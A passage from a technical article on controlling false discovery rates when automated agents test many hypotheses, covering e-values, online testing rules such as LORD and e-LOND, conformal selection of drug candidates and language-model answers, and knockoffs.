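| 3 | 0.012 | 4.6 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 16.7 |
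| 7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 |

No e-value comes close to its threshold, so e-BH reports no markers, while the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reports six. Even the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which is also valid under any dependence, reports one. A step-shaped converter designed around the e-BH thresholds gives the first marker an e-value of 100 and reproduces the Benjamini-Yekutieli result. The loss is smaller when the evidence is stronger. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adding e-BH to language-model methods for finding patterns in AI behaviour reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

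### Building e-values from the data

E-values built directly from the data do better than converted p-values because the agent can concentrate its bet on the results it expects from a real effect. A result of *x* = 2.8 has a one-sided p-value of 0.0026, which the converter turns into an e-value of about 10, while the likelihood ratio for δ = 2.8 is about 50. If the effect is real and of this size, the likelihood ratio reaches 20 in 63% of experiments, and the converted p-value does so in 33%. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level detects the effect 88% of the time.

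The gap widens with many hypotheses. In the example with 100 real effects among a thousand, using one-sided tests at the 5% level, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds about 50 of them and the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction about 20. The e-BH procedure finds about 8 with likelihood ratios and almost none with converted p-values. Wang and Ramdas recover some of the loss by *boosting*. Because e-BH ignores small e-values and rounds the others down to the nearest threshold, part of each bet's budget goes unused. If the agent knows the distribution of the e-values under the null, it can multiply them by a factor that uses the rest of the budget. In this example, a factor of about 1.5 raises the number of real effects found from about 8 to about 15.

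E-values therefore offer little to an agent that has a fixed dataset and reliable p-values. They are more useful when data keep arriving or when nobody knows how to compute a valid p-value directly. Suppose an agent wants to test whether the average of some non-negative measurements is above μ. The sample mean divided by μ is an e-value whatever the distribution of the measurements and however they depend on one another, whereas standard tests for an average need assumptions about both.

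Given enough data, multiplying e-values can also match p-value methods. Vovk and Wang simulated 10,000 observations with a tiny effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The product of the e-values lagged behind Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, for about the first 2,000 observations and then caught up.

### Budgets that discoveries refill

E-BH still needs the full list of hypotheses. An agent that starts a laboratory experiment after each promising result must decide on each hypothesis before it knows how many will follow. The simplest solution splits α in advance, for example by testing the *i*-th hypothesis at α/2^*i*. These thresholds add up to α, but when α is 5%, the tenth is only about 0.00005.

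Foster and Stine proposed *alpha-investing* in 2008 to avoid this collapse. The agent starts with an error budget, called its wealth. A test at threshold α_*j* reduces this wealth by α_*j*/(1 − α_*j*) if it finds nothing, and a discovery adds a fixed reward *b*₀. The agent must choose thresholds that keep its wealth from falling below zero. If it starts with 0.005 and tests at 0.002 without a discovery, it has about 0.003 left. A discovery on the next test, with a reward of 0.045, brings its wealth to about 0.048.

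Foster and Stine's guarantee concerns the average number of false discoveries divided by the average number of discoveries plus a constant. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) points out that this doesn't generally control the false discovery rate itself. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, proved that a broad class of budget rules does control it under three conditions:

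- The p-values of true nulls are independent of one another and of all other p-values.
- The initial wealth *w*₀ and the reward *b*₀ add up to at most α.
- An extra discovery never lowers a later threshold.

One of their rules is LORD (levels based on recent discovery). It uses a decreasing sequence γ₁, γ₂, … that adds up to 1, and its version 2 gives test *t* the threshold

α_*t* = γ_*t**w*₀ + *b*₀ × (sum of γ_(*t*−τ) over all earlier discovery times τ).

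The agent spreads its initial wealth, *w*₀, over all future tests, and each discovery adds an allowance of *b*₀, which is spread in the same way. After *R* discoveries, the thresholds add up to at most *w*₀ + *b*₀*R*, which is no more than α*R* once there is at least one discovery. The expected number of false discoveries therefore grows only as fast as the number of discoveries. Sargsyan has a machine-checked proof for the ratio of average false discoveries to average discoveries, and for the false discovery rate when earlier discoveries don't affect the thresholds.

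Sargsyan also gives an example with five tests, where α = 5%, *w*₀ = 0.005 and *b*₀ = 0.045. His sequence starts with γ₁ = 0.0535 and γ₂ = 0.0116.

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no |

The first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027. The discovery raises the next threshold to 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.0535 × 0.045, or 0.00247. The second p-value is below the ordinary 5% threshold but above this one.

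The order of the tests can affect how many real effects an online rule finds. Javanmard and Montanari found in simulations that when real effects are rare and the most likely hypotheses are tested first, online rules can find more of them than a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that uses all the p-values at once. An agent could use a language model's plausibility scores to order its tests, provided the scores don't come from the data used in those tests.

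Trivial truths are a problem here too, because an agent earns the same reward for confirming a well-known fact as for making a novel discovery. In this example, the reward makes the next threshold about nine times as high as the first.

### Online testing with e-values

LORD's guarantee requires independence, which fails when an agent tests many hypotheses on the same patients. LOND, a related rule, uses the threshold

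α_*t* = αγ_*t*(*R*_(*t*−1) + 1),

where *R*_(*t*−1) is the number of discoveries so far. It allows the form of positive dependence called PRDS. For arbitrary dependence, r-LOND divides this threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t*, just as the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction does for a fixed list.

Xu and Ramdas showed that e-values make the division unnecessary. Their method, e-LOND, uses the LOND threshold and reports a hypothesis when its e-value is at least 1/α_*t*. The proof resembles the one for e-BH. If the method reports a true null at test *t*, the list has at least *R*_(*t*−1) + 1 entries from then on. The null therefore adds at most α_*t**e*_*t*/(*R*_(*t*−1) + 1) = αγ_*t**e*_*t* to the false discovery proportion. The expected value of this contribution is at most αγ_*t*, and the γ's sum to at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most α.

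| Method | Evidence | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| LORD | p-values | True nulls independent of all other tests |
| LOND | p-values | Independence or PRDS |
| r-LOND | p-values | Any |
| e-LOND | e-values | Any |

Xu and Ramdas compared these methods on 1,000 simulated hypotheses, each with 200 observations. E-LOND always found more real effects than r-LOND. Once each test depended on roughly the 150 to 250 tests on either side of it, e-LOND also found more than a version of LORD that ignores discoveries from correlated tests.

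E-LOND allows any dependence between the e-values, but each one must still average at most 1 if its null is true. This condition can fail if the agent chooses hypotheses by looking at the same data it uses to test them. Suppose an agent looks at 1,000 proteins, none of them related to the disease, and tests only the one with the largest difference between patients and healthy people. With the likelihood ratio for δ = 2.8, the e-value for that protein will typically be about 150. E-LOND corrects for the tests that the agent runs, but not for its informal comparisons of the other 999 proteins.

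### Recent gains in power

E-LOND wastes some evidence because it uses only whether each e-value reaches its threshold. If the threshold is 20, an e-value of 2,000 has the same effect as 20, and an e-value just below 20 has none. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, developed two ways to use this evidence. Both find everything that e-LOND finds and sometimes more, under any dependence.

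One method uses *compound e-values*. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the e-BH proof only requires the average e-values of all the true nulls to add up to at most *m*, the number of hypotheses, so a single true null's e-value can average more than 1. This allows hypotheses to share evidence. The online version transfers some evidence from earlier hypotheses to the current one, taking at most 1 unit from each and leaving each discovery enough to stay on the list.

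For example, let α = 0.1 and γ_*t* = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), so that γ₁ is 1/2 and γ₂ is 1/6. The first hypothesis needs an e-value of 20 and gets 26. The second then needs 30 under e-LOND. Since γ₁ is three times γ₂, a donation of 1 unit from the first hypothesis lowers the e-value the second needs by 3, to 27.

If the first ten e-values are all above 110, their donations lower the eleventh threshold to zero, and the method reports the eleventh hypothesis as a discovery regardless of its data. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because one false discovery among eleven is still below 10%. But a laboratory that follows up individual findings should check the original e-value of each one.

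The other method, *online e-closure*, takes every set of hypotheses that might all be true nulls and combines the e-values in each set into one. A new hypothesis joins the list only if, for every set, α times the combined e-value is at least the share of the list that would be false if that set were all true nulls. One of these sets consists of the actual true nulls, so the real false share is never more than α times an e-value. This argument holds at all times at once, so both methods limit the average of the *highest* false share that the list ever reaches. This protects against an agent that stops when its list looks most impressive.

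Xu and colleagues tested the methods on detecting periods of unusual demand in New York taxi data. E-LOND made 8 discoveries within periods that people had marked as unusual, online e-closure made 10, and the donation method made 16. The markings are incomplete, so these counts are only a rough measure of true discoveries. On simulated streams of up to 3,000 hypotheses, the donation method ran in milliseconds, while online e-closure took up to about an hour.

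### Long runs with few discoveries

Budget rules work well as long as discoveries keep coming. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that continued discoveries let an agent test indefinitely without its thresholds shrinking towards zero. But an agent that searches widely for months may find very little, and its thresholds then become extremely strict.

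The table shows this for LORD with the settings from Sargsyan's example, assuming the agent makes a discovery on its first test and none afterwards. The last column gives the chance of detecting an effect that an ordinary two-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time.

| Tests since the discovery | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.00002 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.000002 | 2.5% |
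| 10,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.8% |

If 1% of the agent's hypotheses are true, the nine thousand tests between the last two rows include 90 real effects. The agent would detect about one of them at these thresholds. The false discovery rate stays under control mainly because the agent reports almost nothing.

A new discovery immediately lifts LORD's threshold back to about 0.0024. E-LOND recovers much less, because its γ_*t* depends on the total number of tests. With the same sequence and α = 5%, an agent that has made ten discoveries in its first 999 tests needs an e-value of about 47,000 on its next test. The tenth discovery raised E-LOND's threshold by only a tenth.

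With e-values, the agent can make up for strict thresholds by collecting more data. The logarithm of a well-chosen e-value grows, on average, in proportion to the sample size, so reaching 47,000 takes about 3.6 times as much data as reaching 20. That may be feasible in a simulation but not in a clinical study.

An agent that knows the maximum number of tests it will run can stop reserving error budget for tests beyond that number. If, after one discovery, it splits its budget evenly over the next thousand tests, each gets a threshold of 0.00005. That is a fiftieth of LORD's threshold immediately after a discovery, but about 25 times LORD's threshold a thousand tests later.

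Restarting the budget after a long run without discoveries can increase the chance of a false one. With an initial wealth of 0.005, an agent whose hypotheses are all false has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reporting a discovery. If it restarts every week for a year, that chance can rise to about 23%. In the log for the week with the discovery, the procedure would appear correctly applied, so readers also need to know about the other 51 weeks.

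## Conformal selection of candidates by their predicted properties

The methods described so far start from data that test each hypothesis, but no such data exist for a molecule that nobody has made yet. An agent may have a model that predicts whether the molecule will bind to a target protein, but a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of binding. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, showed how to turn such scores into a shortlist with a bounded false discovery rate, where a false discovery is a shortlisted candidate that would fail in the laboratory. Their method, *conformal selection*, compares the scores of new candidates with those of past candidates whose outcomes are known.

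### From scores to a shortlist

The agent needs a trained model, *m* new candidates, and a *calibration set* of *n* past candidates with measured outcomes that the model didn't train on. When each outcome is simply success or failure, a new candidate with score *s* gets the *conformal p-value*

*p* = (1 + number of calibration failures with a score of at least *s*) / (*n* + 1).

The p-value is small if the candidate scores higher than almost all the known failures. The agent then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the *m* p-values.

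Suppose a laboratory has measured 19 molecules, and nine of them failed. The three highest-scoring failures scored 0.82, 0.61 and 0.55. The agent scores ten new molecules and has to select from them so that, on average, at most 20% of those selected are failures. The table shows the six new molecules with the highest scores.

| Rank | Score | Known failures scoring as high | p-value | Threshold | Shortlisted? |
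|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | yes |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | yes |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | yes |
| 6 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.12 | no |

The other four molecules also miss their thresholds, so the shortlist has five entries. The calculation in effect estimates how many of the five will fail. One of the 19 measured molecules failed with a score of at least 0.74. Adding one to both counts for caution gives 2 in 20, which corresponds to one failure among the ten new molecules, or 20% of the five on the list.

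### Why a poor model costs only power

The null hypothesis is that the candidate will fail. For any *t* between 0 and 1, the conformal p-value satisfies

P(the candidate fails and *p* ≤ *t*) ≤ *t*.

The proof requires the calibration cases and the new candidate to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With the 19 measured molecules and one new one, the new molecule can fail and still have a p-value of 0.05 only if it has the highest score of all the failures among the 20. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of this is at most 1/20. The same argument works for other values of *t*.

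This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. If the scores are random, known failures appear near the top as often as anywhere else, few candidates get small p-values, and the shortlist is usually empty. Jin and Candès show that, with plenty of data, the most powerful score ranks candidates by their probability of success.

However, the model must not train on the calibration set. A model that has memorized the known failures will give them low scores but can still give new failures high scores, which makes the p-values too small.

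The inequality is weaker than the one for an ordinary p-value, which limits how often *p* ≤ *t* among the failures alone. In an example from Jin and Candès, more than 9% of failures have a p-value of 0.05 or less. The p-values are also correlated because they all use the same calibration set. Jin and Candès used a form of the positive dependence condition PRDS to prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate.

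### Results on drug screening

Jin and Candès tested the method on 41,127 molecules screened for activity against HIV, of which about 3% were active. They used 60% of the molecules to train a small neural network and 20% for calibration, then selected candidates from the remaining 8,000 or so. The table gives averages over 100 random splits.

| Target level | Molecules shortlisted | False discovery rate | Share of active molecules found |
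|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.5 | 9.6% | 8% |
| 20% | 64 | 19.6% | 17% |
| 50% | 240 | 49.5% | 41% |

The method met each target almost exactly, but at the 10% level it missed 92% of the active molecules. The network was deliberately simple and trained for only three passes over the data, so a better model would probably find more. A laboratory with cheap assays might prefer the 50% level, which yields about 120 active molecules instead of 24.

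Selecting molecules with standard conformal prediction is a more obvious approach, but it gives much worse results. Standard conformal prediction gives each molecule a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with, say, 90% probability. When Jin and Candès selected every molecule whose set contained only "active", about 80% of the selections were false. At 99% probability, more than 35% were still false. The 90% is an average over all molecules, most of which are inactive, so errors can concentrate in the small group selected as active.

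### Filtering language-model answers

The candidates can also be texts. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) used the method to decide which of a language model's answers to accept without human review. They asked the model each question 20 times and trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct, using the agreement between the answers and other features. They used the classifier's output as the score.

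The method was tested on trivia questions answered by two models, OPT-13B from 2022 and LLaMA-2-13B-chat from 2023. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, and at the 5% level the method accepted almost none of them. Up to a quarter of LLaMA's answers were wrong, and the method accepted half of the correct ones at the same level. A few hundred questions with known answers were enough for training and calibration combined.

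Gui and colleagues also tried asking the models how likely their answers were to be correct, and accepting those rated at 95% or more for a 5% target. This failed to control the false discovery rate, because the models were overconfident, and it also found fewer correct answers. Both models are far behind current ones, so the degree of overconfidence may have changed. But an agent can't assume that its stated confidence matches its accuracy without checking it against known outcomes.

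The guarantee depends on what counts as correct. For the trivia questions, an answer passed if its wording overlapped sufficiently with a reference answer. In a second experiment, a generated chest X-ray report passed if at least 12 of the 14 findings a program extracted from it matched those extracted from a radiologist's report. The method again kept the false discovery rate at its target, though with lower power. Gui and colleagues note that the program's results can differ from a human's judgement. The method is even harder to apply to scientific claims in free text, because few have known outcomes to calibrate on.

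### How many measurements the method needs

No p-value can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), which sets a minimum length for the shortlist. With 999 measured cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the agent screens 100,000 candidates at the 10% level, the procedure can select *k* candidates only if the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × *k*/100,000. This threshold reaches 0.001 when *k* is 1,000, so the procedure selects either at least 1,000 candidates or none.

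This limitation is serious when successes are rare. If only 200 of the 100,000 candidates would succeed, any list of 1,000 is at least 80% false. To keep the false discovery rate at 10%, the procedure can then return a list in at most one run out of eight. This holds even if the model ranks all 200 successes first. In *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, Choi (2026) derives a general limit for a version of the method that calibrates only on failures. If 1% of a very large pool would succeed, the laboratory needs at least 900 measured failures before the method can come close to finding every success at the 10% level.

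The minimum length is *m*/(α(*n* + 1)), so an agent that proposes ten times as many molecules needs ten times as many measured cases to keep the same minimum. The laboratory in the example above would need about 20,000 measurements to allow a shortlist of 50. Discarding unpromising candidates first doesn't help, because the agent would have to apply the same filter to the measured cases to keep them exchangeable with the candidates, so *m* and *n* would shrink together.

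The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and Choi points out that it may not hold for a particular one. If a laboratory's 999 measurements happen to include too few high-scoring failures, an agent that reuses them for every screen will make every shortlist too long.

### When new candidates differ from old ones

Exchangeability holds if the laboratory chose its calibration molecules at random from the library it is now screening. It fails if an AI designs molecules unlike any measured before, or if the results of one round affect which molecules are proposed in the next. An agent that searches for high-scoring designs will also tend to find ones that the model scores too highly and that fail when tested. A calibration set of ordinary molecules contains few such failures.

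The simplest change is in the share of failures. Past data may contain too many successes, for example because chemists measured the molecules they expected to work. Let *f*_old be the share of failures among the measured cases and *f*_new the share in the new pool. Choi assumes that failures have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and proves that with plenty of data the false discovery rate can approach, but not exceed,

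*f*_new × min(1, α/*f*_old).

If 20% of the measured cases failed and 80% of the new candidates would fail, conformal selection with a target false discovery rate of 10% can produce an actual rate of almost 40%. The method stays valid if failures are at least as common among the measured cases as among the new candidates. The share of failures can vary greatly between projects, as it did between targets in Anthropic's protein design campaign.

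Calibrating only on failures removes this problem. The p-value becomes one plus the number of known failures that score at least as high as the candidate, divided by one plus the total number of known failures. In one of Choi's simulations with the 20% and 80% shares, this lowered the false discovery rate from 30% to 4%, but also lowered the share of successes found from 95% to 63%.

This version still assumes that new failures score like known ones, and a small departure from that assumption can push the false discovery rate far above its target. Choi constructs a case with 999 known failures and 2,000 new candidates, 80% of which would fail. If 1.5% of the new failures score higher than every known failure, the false discovery rate can exceed 82% at a target of 10%. This is a worst case, in which the model also gives every real success a low score. But a generator that optimizes the model's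 score could well produce a small group of such high-scoring failures.

### Measuring a random sample of the new candidates

A laboratory can restore the guarantee by measuring a random sample of the new candidates and calibrating on that sample alone. Choi compared this approach with others on 9,980 molecules, using a model that predicts whether a molecule dissolves well in water. Each run selected from 2,000 molecules, about 80% of which were failures, with a target of 10%. The old failures were a random selection in some runs, and in others they were biased by how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water.

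| Calibration data | FDR / power, old failures random | FDR / power, old failures biased |
|---|---|---|
| All old measurements | 39% / 72% | 62% / 94% |
| Old failures only | 4% / 8% | 21% / 40% |
| Old failures and 100 new measurements | 8% / 16% | 18% / 35% |
| 100 new measurements only | 3% / 7% | 3% / 7% |
| 500 new measurements only | 8% / 15% | 7% / 14% |

Adding the old failures to the small new sample doubled the power when those failures were representative, but broke the false discovery rate guarantee when they were not. Only the methods that ignored the old data kept the rate below 10% in both cases. Choi derives a correction that restores the guarantee for the combined data, but every candidate the corrected method selects would also be selected using the new sample alone.

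The 500 measurements for the new sample would on their own identify about 100 soluble molecules, while the resulting shortlist contains fewer than 60. Sampling therefore makes sense mainly for pools much larger than 2,000 molecules, where the minimum length of the shortlist becomes a problem again.

### Weighting for a known shift

If the laboratory knows how its earlier choices were biased, it can correct for the bias without new measurements. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give each measured case a weight equal to how common its features are in the new pool relative to the old data. If oily molecules are twice as common in the old data, each one counts half. The p-value becomes

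*p* = (weight of calibration failures with a score of at least *s* + the candidate's own weight) / (weight of all calibration cases + the candidate's own weight).

A candidate gets a large weight if the laboratory rarely measured others of its kind, and this raises its p-value. With 999 calibration cases that each have weight 1, a candidate with weight 100 can't get a p-value below 9%.

Weighted p-values can violate PRDS, so the usual proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure no longer applies to small samples. Jin and Candès propose a different procedure that calculates a separate threshold for each candidate, though Benjamini-Hochberg also kept the false discovery rate within its target in all their experiments. They tested both procedures on the HIV data after making molecules with high predicted activity more likely to enter the calibration set. The false discovery rate stayed at or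 below targets of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from random fluctuation.

The laboratory knew the exact weights in that test, which is rare in practice. If the estimated weights may be wrong by a factor of up to γ, the bound on the false discovery rate rises to roughly γ² times the target. For a target of 10%, an error of up to a factor of two raises the bound to about 40%. The method also assumes that the earlier choices depended only on recorded features, and that every kind of new candidate had some chance of being measured before, because weighting can't correct for a class of molecules missing from the old data.

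### Errors in the measured outcomes

Laboratory assays can also produce errors. Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, simulated calibration data with errors in the measured outcomes. When the errors made candidates look better than they were, they hid some failures and pushed the false discovery rate above its target. When the errors averaged zero, the method became too conservative and its power fell by more than 20%. If a language model labels the calibration cases, lenient judgements would make candidates look better than they are, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

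Yu and colleagues correct for label errors, such as labels that flip at a rate that depends on the true class, by using the noisy labels to estimate how many selections are false. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, while conformal selection with accurate labels is valid for any sample size.

### Adjusting the shortlist along the way

The basic method requires the agent to fix its model, ranking and target before it looks at the data. Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, relax this by treating selection as a process of elimination. The agent puts measured and new candidates in one ranking and removes them one at a time, starting with the least promising. After each removal it estimates the false share of the remaining new candidates as

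*m*/(*n* + 1) × (1 + measured failures remaining) / (new candidates remaining),

and it stops once the estimate reaches the target. In the example with ten molecules, this leaves the same five.

The agent can use the removed cases, including their outcomes, to retrain its model and rerank the rest. It can also change its priorities, for example by favouring molecules that differ from one another to help keep near-copies of a known success from filling the list. The false discovery rate stays controlled as long as the agent cannot see the outcomes of the measured cases still in the ranking. An agent with access to the whole dataset could easily read them by accident, so the software should withhold them.

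A laboratory may have room for exactly 96 experiments and want to set the target false discovery rate to fit that number. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) extends conformal selection to this case, using e-values to produce a series of shortlists, each with an estimate of the proportion of its candidates that are false discoveries. The laboratory can look at the shortlists before choosing one.

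A useful drug must also meet several requirements, and combining separate shortlists doesn't preserve the guarantee. Suppose one list of 100 molecules contains 10 that don't bind, and another list of 100 contains 10 that don't dissolve. If the lists share 30 molecules, as many as 20 of these could fail one requirement or the other. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single score for the combined requirement. In a simulation with a 30% target, 29% of its selections were false, compared with 38% for one of the simpler alternatives.

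When candidates arrive one at a time, the basic method can also reverse a decision. At the 10% level, a first candidate with a p-value of 0.1 makes the shortlist, but if the second has a p-value of 0.2, neither does. By then the laboratory may have started testing the first. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, set thresholds so that selected candidates are never removed and the false discovery rate is controlled at every step. Their guarantee doesn't cover a changing stream of candidates, and the method receives no feedback on whether its selections succeeded, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a laboratory that uses each result to design the next molecule.

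### Controlling the generator

For a laboratory like this, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how far the generator can move from an earlier version with an acceptable failure rate. The shift between the two versions is known exactly, because each version assigns a probability to every design. If these probabilities are π_old and π_new, the controlled generator produces a design with probability proportional to

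min(π_new, β × π_old).

A larger β lets the generator behave less like the old version and more like the new one. To estimate the failure rate at each β, the method weights the measured outcomes of earlier designs by how much more or less likely the controlled generator would be to produce them. It then raises β in steps and stops before the estimate plus a safety margin exceeds the tolerated rate.

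The average failure rate is then at most the tolerated rate plus a term that grows with how much β would change if one calibration case were different. This bound applies to everything the generator produces, whereas conformal selection limits failures among the shortlisted candidates. The guarantee requires an old version that already meets the tolerated rate. It also assumes exact weights, but these take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

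They tested the method on an artificial problem that imitates protein design, using a small language model with 14 million parameters. Without control, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were soon infeasible. The method kept this share near the chosen limit. Limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the generator wasted fewer evaluations. If six in ten designs fail, a laboratory would still want a shortlist. It could make one by weighted conformal selection, with weights from the generator's known probabilities, if it has a separate set of measured designs for that step.

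## Knockoffs: synthetic variables as negative controls

Conformal selection compares new candidates with known failures. An agent searching for disease markers usually has no list of proteins known to be irrelevant, so the *knockoff* method manufactures one. It generates a synthetic copy of each measured variable, with no link of its own to the outcome. The number of copies that look important then shows how many real variables probably look important by chance. (Laboratories that identify proteins by mass spectrometry use decoy sequences in a similar way.)

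### Information beyond the other variables

Suppose protein A affects a disease and protein B merely rises and falls with A. A test of B alone will find a real association with the disease. Knockoffs instead test whether B carries any information about the disease once A is known. A variable X_*j* is a true null if the outcome Y is independent of X_*j* given all the other variables on the list, so here B is a true null and A is not.

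Testing variables one at a time can also miss real effects. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, give the example of two coin flips and an outcome that occurs when exactly one coin lands heads. Neither coin alone is related to the outcome, but together they determine it.

Regression can estimate the effect of each variable given the others, but its p-values may be invalid when there are many variables, a problem knockoffs avoid by not using p-values. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with 500 observations and 200 variables. In one setting, a true null had a p-value of 0.001 or less in over 2% of runs, more than twenty times too often. In a larger simulation, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure was applied to such p-values with a target false discovery rate of 10%, and the actual rate was above 50%.

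### Building the copies

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2015) introduced the method for linear models with normally distributed noise and more observations than variables. Statisticians call this version *fixed-X* because it treats the measured variables as fixed. The *model-X* version from Candès and colleagues treats them as random. It allows any number of variables and any relationship between them and the outcome, but the analyst must know the variables' joint distribution.

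The copies must meet two conditions:

- Swapping any set of variables with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the variables and copies unchanged.
- The copies are independent of the outcome given the original variables. This holds automatically if the analyst generates them without looking at the outcome.

With two variables and their copies X̃₁ and X̃₂, the swap condition requires, for example, that

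(X₁, X₂, X̃₁, X̃₂) has the same distribution as (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₁, X₂).

The copy of protein B must therefore correlate with protein A exactly as B does. Shuffling B's values among the patients would remove this correlation, and B could then look more important than its shuffled copy just because A matters.

A variable and its copy should be as weakly correlated as possible, so that a model can tell them apart. If proteins A and B are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, each copy can be completely uncorrelated with its original. If their correlation is 0.9, treating both proteins alike gives each copy a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original, which reduces power. Candès and colleagues faced this problem with 377,749 genetic variants measured in 4,913 people, because neighbouring variants are often nearly identical. They grouped correlated variants and tested one representative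 of each group. This yielded twice as many discoveries for Crohn's disease as the original analysis of the same data.

### Why the signs are coin flips

The analyst next fits one model to the originals and copies together and gives each column an importance score, such as the size of its regression coefficient. If Z_*j* is the score of variable *j* and Z̃_*j* the score of its copy, the knockoff statistic is

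W_*j* = Z_*j* − Z̃_*j*.

W is positive when the original variable scores higher than its copy. Other formulas for W also work, as long as swapping a variable with its copy reverses the sign of that variable's W and leaves the others unchanged.

For a true null, W_*j* is equally likely to be positive or negative. A null variable and its copy add nothing about the outcome once the other variables are known, so swapping the two leaves the joint distribution of the variables, copies and outcome unchanged. The swap also turns W_*j* into −W_*j*, so the two values are equally probable. The same argument applies to any set of nulls, so their signs are independent fair coin flips, whatever the sizes of the statistics.

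This argument holds for any model, so an agent can use a language model's plausibility ratings as prior information, as long as each copy gets the same rating as its original. Candès and colleagues found that accurate prior information increased power, and the guarantee holds even if the information is false.

### The knockoff+ threshold

Suppose the method reports every variable with W_*j* ≥ *t*. True nulls fall above *t* as often as below −*t*, so the number of statistics below −*t* gives a cautious estimate of the number of false discoveries. For a target level *q*, the *knockoff+* threshold is the smallest *t* > 0 for which

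(1 + number of W_*j* ≤ −*t*) / (number of W_*j* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*.

The table shows an example with twelve markers, sorted by the size of W.

| Size of W | Higher score | Markers so far | Copies so far | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | marker | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 100% |
| 3.6 | marker | 2 | 0 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 3.0 | marker | 3 | 0 | 1/3 = 33% |
| 2.7 | marker | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 25% |
| 2.2 | marker | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 20% |
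| 1.9 | copy | 5 | 1 | 2/5 = 40% |
| 1.5 | marker | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 33% |
| 1.4 | marker | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 29% |
| 1.1 | marker | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 25% |
| 1.0 | marker | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 22% |
| 0.8 | marker | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 20% |
| 0.6 | copy | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 30% |

At the 20% level the threshold is 0.8, and the method reports ten markers. At the 10% level it reports none.

To see why this controls the false discovery rate, let *R* be the number of reported variables, V⁺ the number of true nulls with W_*j* ≥ *t*, and V⁻ the number with W_*j* ≤ −*t*. The threshold rule ensures that 1/*R* is at most *q*/(1 + V⁻), so

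false discovery proportion = V⁺/*R* ≤ *q* × V⁺/(1 + V⁻).

For a fixed *t*, if *N* true nulls have statistics of magnitude *t* or more, V⁺ behaves like the number of heads in *N* fair coin flips. The average of V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is then 1 − 1/2^*N*, which is less than 1. Barber and Candès proved that the average is still at most 1 when the data determine *t*, so the false discovery rate is at most *q*.

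The added 1 matters most for short lists. Without it, the method would report at least one variable whenever the statistic with the largest absolute value was positive. If every variable were a true null, that would happen half the time, giving a false discovery rate of at least 50%.

But the added 1 also keeps the numerator from falling below 1, so at the 10% level the method must report at least ten variables or none. If only eight variables matter, any list of ten is at least 20% false, so to keep the average at 10% the method can return a list in at most half of all runs. Unlike the minimum for conformal selection, this one doesn't grow with the number of candidates, but it still makes knockoffs a poor choice for an agent that expects to find three markers.

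The copies are random, so a second set can lead to a different list of selected variables. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) addresses this by converting each run's results into e-values and averaging them, which preserves control of the false discovery rate. If an agent instead redraws the copies until it gets a list it prefers, that control is no longer guaranteed.

### Errors in the model of the variables

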